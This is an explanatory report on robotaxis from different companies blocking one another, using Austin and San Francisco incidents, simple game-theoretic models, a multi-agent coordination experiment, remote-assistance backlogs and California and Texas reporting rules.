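In late October 2026, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab blocked one another on a narrow Austin street with parked cars on both sides. The radio station 610 KONA, in *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street*, gives the date as 25 October and reports that a Formula 1 race that weekend had brought out extra robotaxis. The Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal gives the fullest description of the video of the standoff in *誰會讓路？*.

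The Cybercab and the Waymo were heading the same way, and the Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car. The Waymo drove around it into the middle of the street and met the Zoox coming the other way. The Zoox backed up little by little, as if to give way, until a parked car behind it blocked it. The Waymo kept closing in, although it seemed to have enough space to pass beside the Zoox. The video stops before any of the three gets free, so it doesn't show how long the standoff lasted or what ended it.

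The Chinese technology site 快科技, citing the person who filmed, reports instead that the Cybercab reversed to make way and went back and forth several times without success. World Journal's version fits the layout better, because the Zoox was the car in the Waymo's path. A mix-up over names might explain the difference. The radio item calls all three vehicles "cybercabs", and somebody retelling the story could have done the same, using "the cybercab reversed" to mean the Zoox. Alternatively, both cars may have reversed at different moments. None of these accounts quotes any of the three companies.

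If World Journal is right, the Zoox could not back up and was waiting for the Waymo, which was waiting for the Zoox to keep reversing. That makes a loop in the wait-for graph, with the Cybercab outside it, waiting for the lane to clear. But if there was room to pass, the loop existed only because of how the Waymo's system was driving. The Waymo could have ended the standoff by steering to one side, and may have done so after the video stopped.

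A viewer suggested that the Waymo had mistaken the Zoox's front for its rear and thought it was following a slow car. Zoox's vehicles can drive in either direction without turning round, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*. A Zoox reversing away from a Waymo therefore moves just like one driving ahead of it. A following car closes up when the gap grows and doesn't try to squeeze past, which matches the description. But the Waymo had presumably tracked the Zoox as it approached, which would have shown that it was oncoming traffic. The Waymo might also have recognised that the Zoox was giving way and moved into the space it left. The viewer's guess is plausible, but the video isn't enough to confirm it.

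The reports don't explain why the Cybercab had stopped either. It may have pulled in behind the parked car to let the Zoox through. But a car that stops at the side may also be picking up a passenger, and then the car behind can reasonably drive around it. If the Cybercab was yielding but the Waymo's driving system treated it as picking up a passenger, the Waymo drove into the space left for the Zoox. This is conjecture, but it would explain how three cars could block one another without any of them doing anything unusual.

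### Whether all three companies served the public

According to 快科技, Austin was the only city in the world where all three companies ran robotaxi services at the same time. Waymo and Tesla did both operate there. In March 2026, FOX 7 Austin's *'Zoox' self-driving cars to roll out in Austin* relayed a city list that classed both companies as "deployed", and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported the Cybercab's launch there on 3 September.

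Zoox's vehicles were on Austin's streets but not yet open to the public. FOX 7 Austin reported in March that rides were starting for Zoox employees and that people on a waiting list would follow later in the year. InsideEVs adds that employees' families and friends could ride too. In August, the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval* (2026) described Austin as "coming soon". In mid-November, CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* named only Las Vegas and San Francisco as having public rides, and on 21 November the Los Angeles Times still listed public service in Austin as a future step.

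Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) counts Austin among the cities where Zoox had carried riders, which is consistent with the other reports if riders include employees and their guests. Either way, the standoff involved three different driving systems that had to share one lane.

### A Cybercab between two Waymos

On 3 November 2026, Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Cybercab in Austin, posted a photo of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with his car. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Alvarez (2026) reports that Dowling said the Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane, while another Waymo came up behind him. A second photo, taken from the street, shows the Cybercab between the two. Alvarez doesn't include comment from any company or say how the standoff ended.

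The Cybercab could not move forwards or backwards. The Waymo in front could perhaps have reversed or steered back into its own lane, and the one behind could have backed up to let the Cybercab retreat. Waymo therefore ran both cars that could have ended the standoff. By Dowling's account, though, the standoff began with a plain driving error, and a human driver in the Cybercab's position would have been just as stuck. The incident is weaker evidence of a clash between two driving systems than the October video is.

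Other recorded meetings ended well. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a driverless Tesla in Austin swerved away from an oncoming Waymo that appeared to cross the yellow lines as it turned. Tesla later published its own clips alongside a safety report. Infobae describes one in which a Tesla stops in its lane while a Waymo makes a wide right turn partly into that lane and then drives on. In another, filmed at night, a Tesla brakes for a car from Avride, a smaller robotaxi company, that merges too close in front of it. Avride tests in Austin with a safety driver at the wheel, so that clip may not show two driverless cars.

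Tesla selected these clips to support its claims about safety. Its report covers 3.3 million miles of autonomous driving, and the company had no reason to include meetings in which its own car was at fault. The three videos of a Waymo turning into a Tesla's lane came from an influencer called TslaChan, who supplied the February video, a Tesla passenger and Tesla itself. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react* describes an earlier clip of the two cars face to face, which also came from inside the Tesla. These videos may not show a weakness in how Waymos turn, since Waymo's passengers and cameras may have recorded Teslas turning into Waymos' lanes.

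In the clips, ordinary caution is enough when the Waymo is halfway through a turn. The Tesla only has to brake, because the Waymo then finishes its turn and clears the lane. On the October street, braking would have left both cars where they were.

Nobody has published a rate for meetings between different companies' autonomous vehicles. Austin's public dashboard listed 238 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2023 and 25 March 2026, about a third of which were safety concerns. The other categories FOX 7 Austin mentions include near misses and blocked traffic, but none covers such meetings. They should be common where several fleets share the streets. If three fleets are the same size and mix freely, two out of three robotaxis a car meets will belong to another company.

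### Why good policies can fail together

Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, comments that robotaxis learned to cope with erratic human drivers and now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. This is an opinion about the October video, without data, but the difficulty is real. A company can adjust its software to human drivers because its cars meet them all day, and to its own cars because it can simulate as many as it likes. It can't run or change a rival's software.

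Suppose two cars arrive at the same time at opposite ends of a narrow stretch, with room to wait at each end. Each car follows one of three policies.

- A *patient* car waits at its end until no other car is waiting or coming.
- An *assertive* car drives in at 5 metres per second and brakes only when an oncoming car is 4 metres away.
- A car that *reverses early* drives in, backs out as soon as it sees another car in the stretch, and tries again when the stretch is empty.

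| | Patient | Assertive | Reverses early |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient** | stick | pass | pass |
| **Assertive** | pass | collide | pass |
| **Reverses early** | pass | pass | stick |

Two patient cars end up in a deadlock, two cars that reverse early end up in a livelock, and two assertive cars crash. A car travelling at 5 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 2.5 metres to stop, so braking 4 metres from the other car is enough if that car has already stopped. If both are moving, they need 5 metres between them, so when they brake at 4 metres they collide at about 2.2 metres per second each. An emergency brake that allowed for the other car's speed would prevent the crash but leave them stuck nose to nose.

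In this table every mixed pair passes, but every policy fails against a copy of itself, so no policy passes in all three columns. A street with several makers' cars could therefore have fewer standoffs than a street with only one maker's, because differences between the cars break ties. Hammond and colleagues contrast situations like this with games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a game such as chess, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, so a developer can perfect it in isolation. When two agents need to coordinate their actions, a policy can be excellent with one partner and useless with another.

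The mixed pairs also pass each other only if the street has room. If a parked car is behind the car that reverses early, the reversing car can't get out of the way, and the assertive car follows it until the two are nose to nose. World Journal describes a similar situation in Austin.

A company can fix the failures between its own cars by adding a convention, but two companies' conventions may not match. Suppose that on narrow streets company X's software always lets the car going uphill go first, while company Y's always lets the car with the longer way to reverse go first. Each rule settles every meeting within its own fleet, except for ties (flat streets for X, equal distances for Y). When an X car meets a Y car, each applies its own company's rule. If each rule favours each car half the time, independently of the other rule, the outcomes are as follows.

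- In half of the meetings, both rules pick the same car and the two pass.
- In a quarter, each car calculates that it goes first, and both drive in.
- In a quarter, each calculates that the other goes first, and both wait.

Two rules that never fail within their own fleets therefore fail in half of all meetings between the two fleets. Just keeping the policies different would have been safer in this case than giving each fleet a rule that works perfectly within it.

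Signals depend on conventions too. Suppose X's car signals a request to go first by creeping forward half a metre, then waits three seconds for the other driver to pull aside or flash the headlights. If nothing happens, it creeps forward again. Y's car treats any movement towards it as a claim to the lane and starts only after the other car has stood still for five seconds. Both habits work with human drivers, who flash their headlights at X's car or drive through ahead of Y's. But when the two cars meet, Y's car never pulls aside or flashes its headlights, and X's car never stands still long enough for Y's to start. If each creep takes one second, X's car will be 7.5 metres into the narrow stretch after a minute, blocking Y's car even if it then stops.

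Better hardware would not correct such a misunderstanding. Waymo and Zoox use radar and laser sensors as well as cameras, while Tesla uses only cameras, according to The Texas Tribune. Cars with different sensors can measure the same gap differently, but X's and Y's cars would stay stuck even if both measured every movement perfectly.

A public rule for narrow streets could replace the companies' own conventions. Austin can't make one for autonomous vehicles, because Texas leaves such rules to the state, according to FOX 7 Austin. The city can only raise concerns with the companies and give them information, such as maps of school zones.

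### Language models with opposite rules for ambulances

Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when two competent drivers have learned incompatible conventions. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, by training each one further on specialised examples. One learned the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of moving left. GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote the examples from each country's rules, and people checked them.

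In each run, a third model that can interpret images described a road scene to both versions, and each then chose an action. The run failed if the two did not leave the emergency vehicle a clear path. The specialised models failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while the original model without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). That difference is far too large to be chance, even with so few runs.

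The researchers deliberately created the conflict by training the models on opposite rules and putting them on the same road. No real authority would have both rules in force there, so the 77.5% figure doesn't estimate how often real vehicles would fail. The models were also fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, and robotaxi companies don't use such models for driving. A current model might well detect that the other vehicle was moving the wrong way.

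Each specialised model had learned a rule that works for millions of drivers, and would probably have done well in a test with a copy of itself. But the extra training made the two coordinate much worse with each other than the untuned models did. The untuned models presumably did well because they were copies of each other and tended to choose the same side.

That is the reverse of the table above, in which copies fail because they make the same choice on the narrow stretch. Cars that have to clear a path need a common rule so that they do make the same choice. Two cars from one maker therefore have an advantage when clearing a path, but a disadvantage on the narrow stretch unless the maker has added a tie-breaking rule.

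### Whether more capable systems would fail less

Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, although it may still cause harm in the near term. The October video offers some support for this. If the Waymo had room to pass, it only needed to detect the space and the fact that the Zoox had stopped backing up, which required no convention or message from the Zoox. A system that drops a wrong prediction after a few seconds would get out of many standoffs like this.

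The survey also gives reasons why capability may not be enough. Some decisions leave no time for an exchange. For example, two cars 40 metres apart, each driving towards the other at 10 metres per second, meet in two seconds. Communication can also use too many resources or reveal private information. The agents must know in advance what they need to agree on, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation. Even when they can talk, they have to connect the same words to the same actions. Cars X and Y had plenty of time and a clear view of each other, but they interpreted the same half-metre movement differently.

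Making the planners more intelligent also doesn't settle which of two equally good conventions to use. If the rule about hills and the rule about reversing distances work equally well, even a very capable planner has no reason to replace its company's rule with the other's. Each planner could learn the other's rule from repeated meetings, but both might switch at once and still follow different rules. Hammond and colleagues list the compatibility of conventions that arise in separate groups of agents as a subject for further research.

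Competition makes the prediction even less certain. An assertive car goes first against either of the other two policies in the table, so a company can save its passengers a little time by making its cars more assertive, as long as its rivals don't do the same. In the survey's terms, this part of the problem is conflict rather than miscoordination. Miscoordination is expected to shrink as agents become more capable, but Hammond and colleagues warn that outcomes in conflicts may get worse as agents pursue their own objectives more skilfully. How much this matters for robotaxis depends on whether companies think saving a few seconds per trip is worth an occasional standoff, and none has published such a calculation.

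### A game between unlike vehicles

Vehicles with different objectives can in theory settle into compatible behaviour. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, model vehicles that each minimise a cost of their own. Leaving out some technical detail, the cost of vehicle *i* at each moment is

*fᵢ* + Σ *λᵢⱼ* *K*(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the other vehicles *j*. The term *fᵢ* covers the vehicle's own concerns, such as keeping its preferred speed and avoiding obstacles. *K* is a penalty that depends on the distance between the positions *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* and typically falls as they move apart. The weight *λᵢⱼ* expresses how much vehicle *i* minds being near vehicle *j*. The weights don't have to match, so a cautious vehicle can have a weight of 4 towards an assertive one whose weight in return is only 1. The model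 adds up these costs over the journey, together with a final cost for ending far from the target.

The researchers look for policies that form a Nash equilibrium. Finding one directly is slow, because each vehicle's best policy depends on all the others'. They instead use a *potential function*, a single quantity whose minimum is an equilibrium. For two vehicles that both have the weight *λ*, it is the journey total of

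*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *λK*.

If vehicle 1 changes its policy, only *f*₁ and *λK* change, so the potential and vehicle 1's cost change by exactly the same amount. The same is true for vehicle 2. At the potential's minimum, neither vehicle can lower its cost by changing only its own policy.

This also limits how much the vehicles lose by pursuing their own interests. Their combined cost includes *λK* twice, once for each vehicle, while the potential includes it once. If no cost is negative, the combined cost is therefore between one and two times the potential, so minimising the potential gives a combined cost at most twice the lowest possible. Hu and colleagues prove this limit for any number of vehicles whose weights match in pairs.

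If two vehicles' weights are unequal, multiplying one vehicle's costs can make them equal. With weights of 1 and 4, multiplying all of the assertive vehicle's costs by 4 makes both weights 4 without changing which policy that vehicle prefers. With three or more vehicles, this works only if the product of the weights around every loop is the same in both directions. Suppose vehicle 1 has a weight of 2 towards vehicle 2, as does vehicle 2 towards 3 and vehicle 3 towards 1, while all the weights in the other direction are 1. The products are 8 and 1, so no multipliers make every pair match. The minimum is then only an approximate equilibrium, in which a vehicle could still gain by changing its policy, but by at most an amount the researchers call *α*.

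In the model, each vehicle has very little information about the others while driving. Its policy depends on the time and on its own state, such as its position and speed, but not on where the other vehicles are. Their expected positions influence the policy only beforehand, through the objective it minimises. The proposed method trains the policies together in one calculation, and they then run separately.

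Such a policy resembles a railway timetable. If vehicle 1 is due to leave a narrow stretch at second 10, vehicle 2's policy may have it enter at second 12. If vehicle 1 breaks down halfway, vehicle 2's policy has no information about that, and only a separate emergency system could stop vehicle 2. But the vehicles need much less sensing, communication and computing, a reduction that Hu and colleagues consider necessary for large fleets. Their simulations include overtaking, lane changes and crossings with priorities.

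The joint calculation also settles which car goes first, whereas a Waymo and a Zoox on a real street might have conflicting policies. In the yielding game, letting either car go first can be an equilibrium, and the two equilibria may have equally low potential. Joint training picks one and builds it into both policies. If two companies trained their policies separately, each company might choose the equilibrium in which its own car goes first. Both cars would then try to go first, even though each policy is part of an equilibrium.

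### Testing one maker's software against another's

Simulation could reveal such mismatches before the cars meet on a street. The searches for deadlocks and collisions described earlier used copies of a single driving system in each scenario, so they can't show how two different systems would interact. Hammond and colleagues observe more generally that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though these systems will soon interact, and they recommend evaluating agents with diverse partners.

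A first experiment could use existing software. Cheng and colleagues searched for deadlocks in two systems, Roach and OpenCDA, which both run in the same simulator. Their detector needs only the cars' movements, so in principle it would work with both systems in one scenario. Researchers would run the same set of meetings with two Roach cars, two OpenCDA cars, and one of each. If the mixed pairs deadlocked less often than either matched pair, the differences between the systems would be breaking ties, as in the table of three policies. More deadlocks in the mixed pairs than in both matched pairs would suggest incompatible conventions.

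The number of combinations is manageable for commercial robotaxis. Austin's list in March 2026 named six companies that were mapping, testing or carrying passengers, which makes 15 mixed pairs. Whenever one company updated its software, its five pairs would need testing again. Each company could keep its source code private by supplying a sealed program that receives simulated sensor data and returns steering and braking commands. The simulator would have to generate camera images for Tesla and matching camera, radar and laser data for Waymo and Zoox, all from the same scene.

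## How blocked vehicles are freed, and when rescue cannot keep up

Testing won't find every mismatch before the cars meet on a street, so operators also need ways to free cars that have blocked each other. A robotaxi can wait, reverse or take another route, get advice from a remote worker, or stand still until somebody comes to move it, roughly in order of effort. The last two options depend on people, and a city-wide event can leave hundreds of cars needing help from the same few people at once.

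### Waiting, reversing and rerouting

Waiting is the right response to most blockages, because the other vehicle usually moves and only time is lost. But waiting can't end a deadlock, so a car needs a time limit after which it tries something else. A long limit holds up traffic, while a short one makes the car reverse or request help when a few more seconds would have been enough.

Reversing 30 metres to a junction at 1.5 metres per second takes 20 seconds if the road is clear and the software permits it. If five cars have queued behind, they have to back out first, and some of their drivers may refuse. In the Austin standoff between three makers' cars, a parked car stopped the Zoox from retreating any further. Rerouting also needs a way out, such as a side street or room to turn.

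### Asking a person for advice

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist their vehicles. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares remote assistants at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo's reply describes its remote assistance in more detail.

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It keeps control of its own driving and goes on trying to answer the question itself.
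2. The system assigns the question to a free agent with the right certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent gives a piece of information or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle.
4. The car checks the advice against current conditions and follows or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, which may come from any other car.

On average, an agent answers a car's question in "a matter of seconds." Transmission takes up little of that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves its question before the agent replies.

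Motional, another robotaxi company, gave Senator Markey an example that resembles a standoff. When one of its cars finds a pickup area temporarily blocked, an agent can suggest two lane changes in a row to get around it. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has fallen to about 6%, which the company attributes to improvements in the cars' own lane changing and avoidance.

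Some companies can also move a car remotely. Tesla's operators can move a car a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour onto the shoulder of a fast road, but as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training. The tool wouldn't help a car that is nose to nose with another, because that car needs to reverse.

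Remote advice can also be wrong. According to The Texas Tribune, federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 because an agent had wrongly told it that it could. In a standoff, the advice may also be uncoordinated. If two blocked Waymos each ask for help, the shared pool may assign them to different agents, who could tell both cars to back up or both to go. A single agent who saw both requests could choose which car moves first, but Waymo doesn't mention any such arrangement in its letter.

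### Sending someone to move the car

If nobody can solve the problem remotely, somebody has to go to the car. Motional may send nearby field staff. Police officers and firefighters often get there first. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with a state regulator, describes what the city's firefighters do. They try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't reposition the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive the car away.

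Freeing a vehicle can be quick when a trained person is on the spot. After a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance, which had to take another street. A police officer drove the Waymo into a garage within two minutes of reaching it. The Austin Chronicle reports that four or five Waymos had stacked up at a junction a short distance away, with ambulances backing up behind them. Responders gave hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars left only after somebody contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

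Ordinary road users sometimes have to help too. Motor1 reports that the woman stuck for 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a traffic light was able to leave when one of them reversed and opened a gap, and a stranger from the car behind guided her through it.

### How a backlog forms

A remote agent is, in Coffman and colleagues' terms, a resource that many cars share, and a stopped car holds its piece of road while it waits for an agent. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. That is enough as long as few cars need help at once.

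Suppose a fleet has 800 cars on the road and 40 people to answer their requests for help, each of which takes 30 seconds. Together they can handle 80 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening each car asks once an hour, so about 13 requests arrive per minute and seven people could handle them. If something makes every car ask once every five minutes instead, 160 requests arrive per minute and the backlog grows by 80 a minute.

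It doesn't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask again. If *W* cars are waiting, only 800 − *W* are driving, so

(800 − *W*)/5

new requests arrive per minute. The backlog levels off when this equals the 80 that the staff can answer, which happens at *W* = 400. By then half the fleet is standing still, and each request takes an average of 400/80 = 5 minutes. The pile-up is fast, with about 250 cars waiting after five minutes and 350 after ten.

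The 40 people work as quickly as before and every car eventually gets an answer, so this is a queue, not a deadlock. But the cars wait in traffic lanes and junctions, where they get in the way of other vehicles. If some of those are robotaxis that then ask for help too, requests arrive even faster.

An operator could restore the balance by doubling the staff, halving the time per answer, halving the number of requests per car or taking half the cars off the road. According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, adds agents or makes fewer robotaxis available. But withdrawing cars takes time, because each one has to drive somewhere first and may need help on the way.

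### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog delayed the answers, and some cars waited at junctions on streets that were already congested.

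Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The timeline combines this filing with SFMTA's.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
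| about 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power, and the city's emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| about 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo holds it up on the way |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

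Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours. The substation incident doesn't contradict this, since that car may have stopped for another reason. Suspending the service apparently did not clear the streets quickly (last row). The cars still had to park or return to a depot, and Waymo brought them back in waves.

The hotline for emergency services was also backed up. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold, according to SFMTA. The calls averaged five minutes, but one person stayed on the line for 53. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stopped Waymo delayed one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes.

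Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Waymo's account supports his diagnosis, because each car behaved as designed and the design depended on a person soon being free. But the confirmation checks were part of the software, so the failure involved both the cars' design and the staffing.

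Some of the stopped cars were not waiting for an agent. A resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his home. If the first was waiting for an agent's confirmation and the other four were queued behind it, the delay in answering the first car held up all five.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. In the invented example, halving the requests would stop the backlog from growing. Many cars might also stop at the same time for reasons other than dark signals. On 4 July 2026, dozens of driverless vehicles stalled in travel lanes and parking areas around San Francisco's fireworks show, according to Benzinga's *San Francisco Mayor Calls for Stricter Robotaxi Rules After Waymo Traffic Chaos* (2026), which relays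 a local newspaper report. More than 100,000 people had gathered on the waterfront.

### A common fault in Wuhan

A fleet can also stop without any backlog. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time on the streets of Wuhan. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some stood on overpasses and elevated roads and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide.

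Gioino calls the San Francisco power cut probably the closest parallel to the Wuhan stoppage. The effects on traffic were similar, but the mechanisms appear to differ. San Francisco's backlog built up over an evening as cars reached junctions where the traffic lights were out and sent requests for help. In Wuhan the cars stopped at the same time on separate roads, so they can't have been waiting for one another to move. The simultaneous stops in different places point to a fault in something the cars all shared, such as software or a data connection. Gioino gives no cause beyond a glitch, so the exact fault remains unknown.

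These were stalls, as this report uses the term. A stall can still start a jam, because the stopped car occupies space that other vehicles need to get out of each other's way.

Cars A and B could get past each other on the one-lane street if A backed into a driveway to let B through. A car stalled across the driveway prevents this, just as the parked car behind A did earlier. Two stopped Waymos blocked a third on the dead-end street in San Francisco two weeks before the power cut.

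Suppose 40 cars a minute use a two-lane elevated road, and a stalled robotaxi closes one lane, leaving room for 25 a minute. The queue grows by 15 cars a minute, which at 7 metres per car in two lanes is about 50 metres a minute, or about 3 kilometres after an hour. A tow truck coming from behind has to get through this queue. If there is no shoulder and both lanes are completely blocked, the result is a deadlock, because the truck cannot get through until the queue moves and the queue cannot move until the truck clears the road. The truck could break the deadlock by approaching from the other end.

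A jam can also outlast the stall that caused it. In the earlier example, seven cars circle a block on a one-way ring with eight places. If one stalls, the others soon stop behind it, and a car from a side street may take the free place. Towing the stalled car frees a place again, but if another car from a side street takes it before the ring starts moving, all eight places are full and the cars are deadlocked, even though every car works.

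### What the official counts include

The California Public Utilities Commission defines a *stoppage event* as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which an autonomous vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance, including remote assistance. The commission noted in its decision that, before it introduced this measure, companies didn't have to give detailed reports of stops that didn't involve a collision.

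Waymo treats its reports of these events as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company declined to give regulators figures publicly on 9 January. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily disclosed that its cars had logged 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area during the power cut, an average of nearly two for each of the 829 cars. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours. The car eventually continued on its own in over 96% of cases. SFMTA calculates that as many as 64 events ended with somebody retrieving the car.

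Waymo points out that the total can include cars in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, so it isn't a count of blocked junctions. Five Waymos queued behind one another could add five events. Waymo also says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether remote help was necessary. San Francisco can't check for such queues because it has no access to the locations and durations of the stops.

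The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, uses a narrower definition. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a *vehicle immobilization* is a stop in an active travel lane that ends only when somebody retrieves the vehicle or a human drives it, in person or remotely. A car that drives on after advice from an agent doesn't count. This definition would therefore exclude over 96% of the stops in the power cut, even though the paper gives the power cut as an example of immobilization.

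Companies must state in each report whether several of their own vehicles were immobilized at the same time. This comes closest to a count of vehicles blocking each other, but it would miss a standoff between a Waymo and a Zoox. It would also include a case like the one in Wuhan, where many cars of one company stopped without blocking each other.

Cities mostly measure these incidents by counting complaints. SFMTA found 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one autonomous vehicle. The agency drew on calls to the city and reports from firefighters and transit operators, and it believes the true number was higher because staff were too busy to record every incident.

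Austin's log, begun in 2023, had 230 issues in early March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune, and 248 by the end of April. Besides near misses and blocked traffic, it includes collisions and cases in which cars failed to follow police directions. City officials note that nobody has independently verified the submitted reports. A larger fleet or more public attention could raise the number without any change in how the cars behave.

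None of these records singles out vehicles that were waiting for each other. They show where or how long a car stood still, or who complained, but not what the car was waiting for. A report would need to identify the vehicle or obstacle in the car's way and, if it was a vehicle, say whether it was itself waiting. The companies could presumably get much of this from their logs, but they have been reluctant to publish even simpler figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' letters, found that all seven had refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles.

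### Rules on response times and notices

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, required autonomous vehicle companies to maintain a dedicated emergency phone line and to let emergency officials move a vehicle. Under the rules that implement it, described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials send a message closing off an emergency area, companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

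Police officers can also issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to a company when they observe an alleged traffic violation. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer reports a clear danger of injury. The Assembly's paper gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for these notices, but *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, gives 1 July. The later date is more likely, because a June report by Motor1 describes the notices as still to come.

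The DMV can now respond to problems in stages, by demanding information about risky behaviour or limiting a company's fleet size, area or hours. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. Limiting fleet size could reduce the kind of backlog that formed during the power cut.

Texas has required autonomous vehicle companies to obtain state authorization since the end of May 2026. They must supply a plan for how emergency responders should deal with their vehicles and certify that the vehicles can obey traffic law. Austin can't set its own rules, but it expected companies to keep cars about 1,000 feet away from major emergencies. On 1 March, the excluded area was much smaller and took too long to set up.

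California's 30-second rule would clearly have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone, but it sets a deadline for answering the call, not for moving the car. The two-minute rule likewise sets a deadline for the company to send an instruction to its fleet. A car blocked head-on by another can receive that instruction on time and still be unable to leave.
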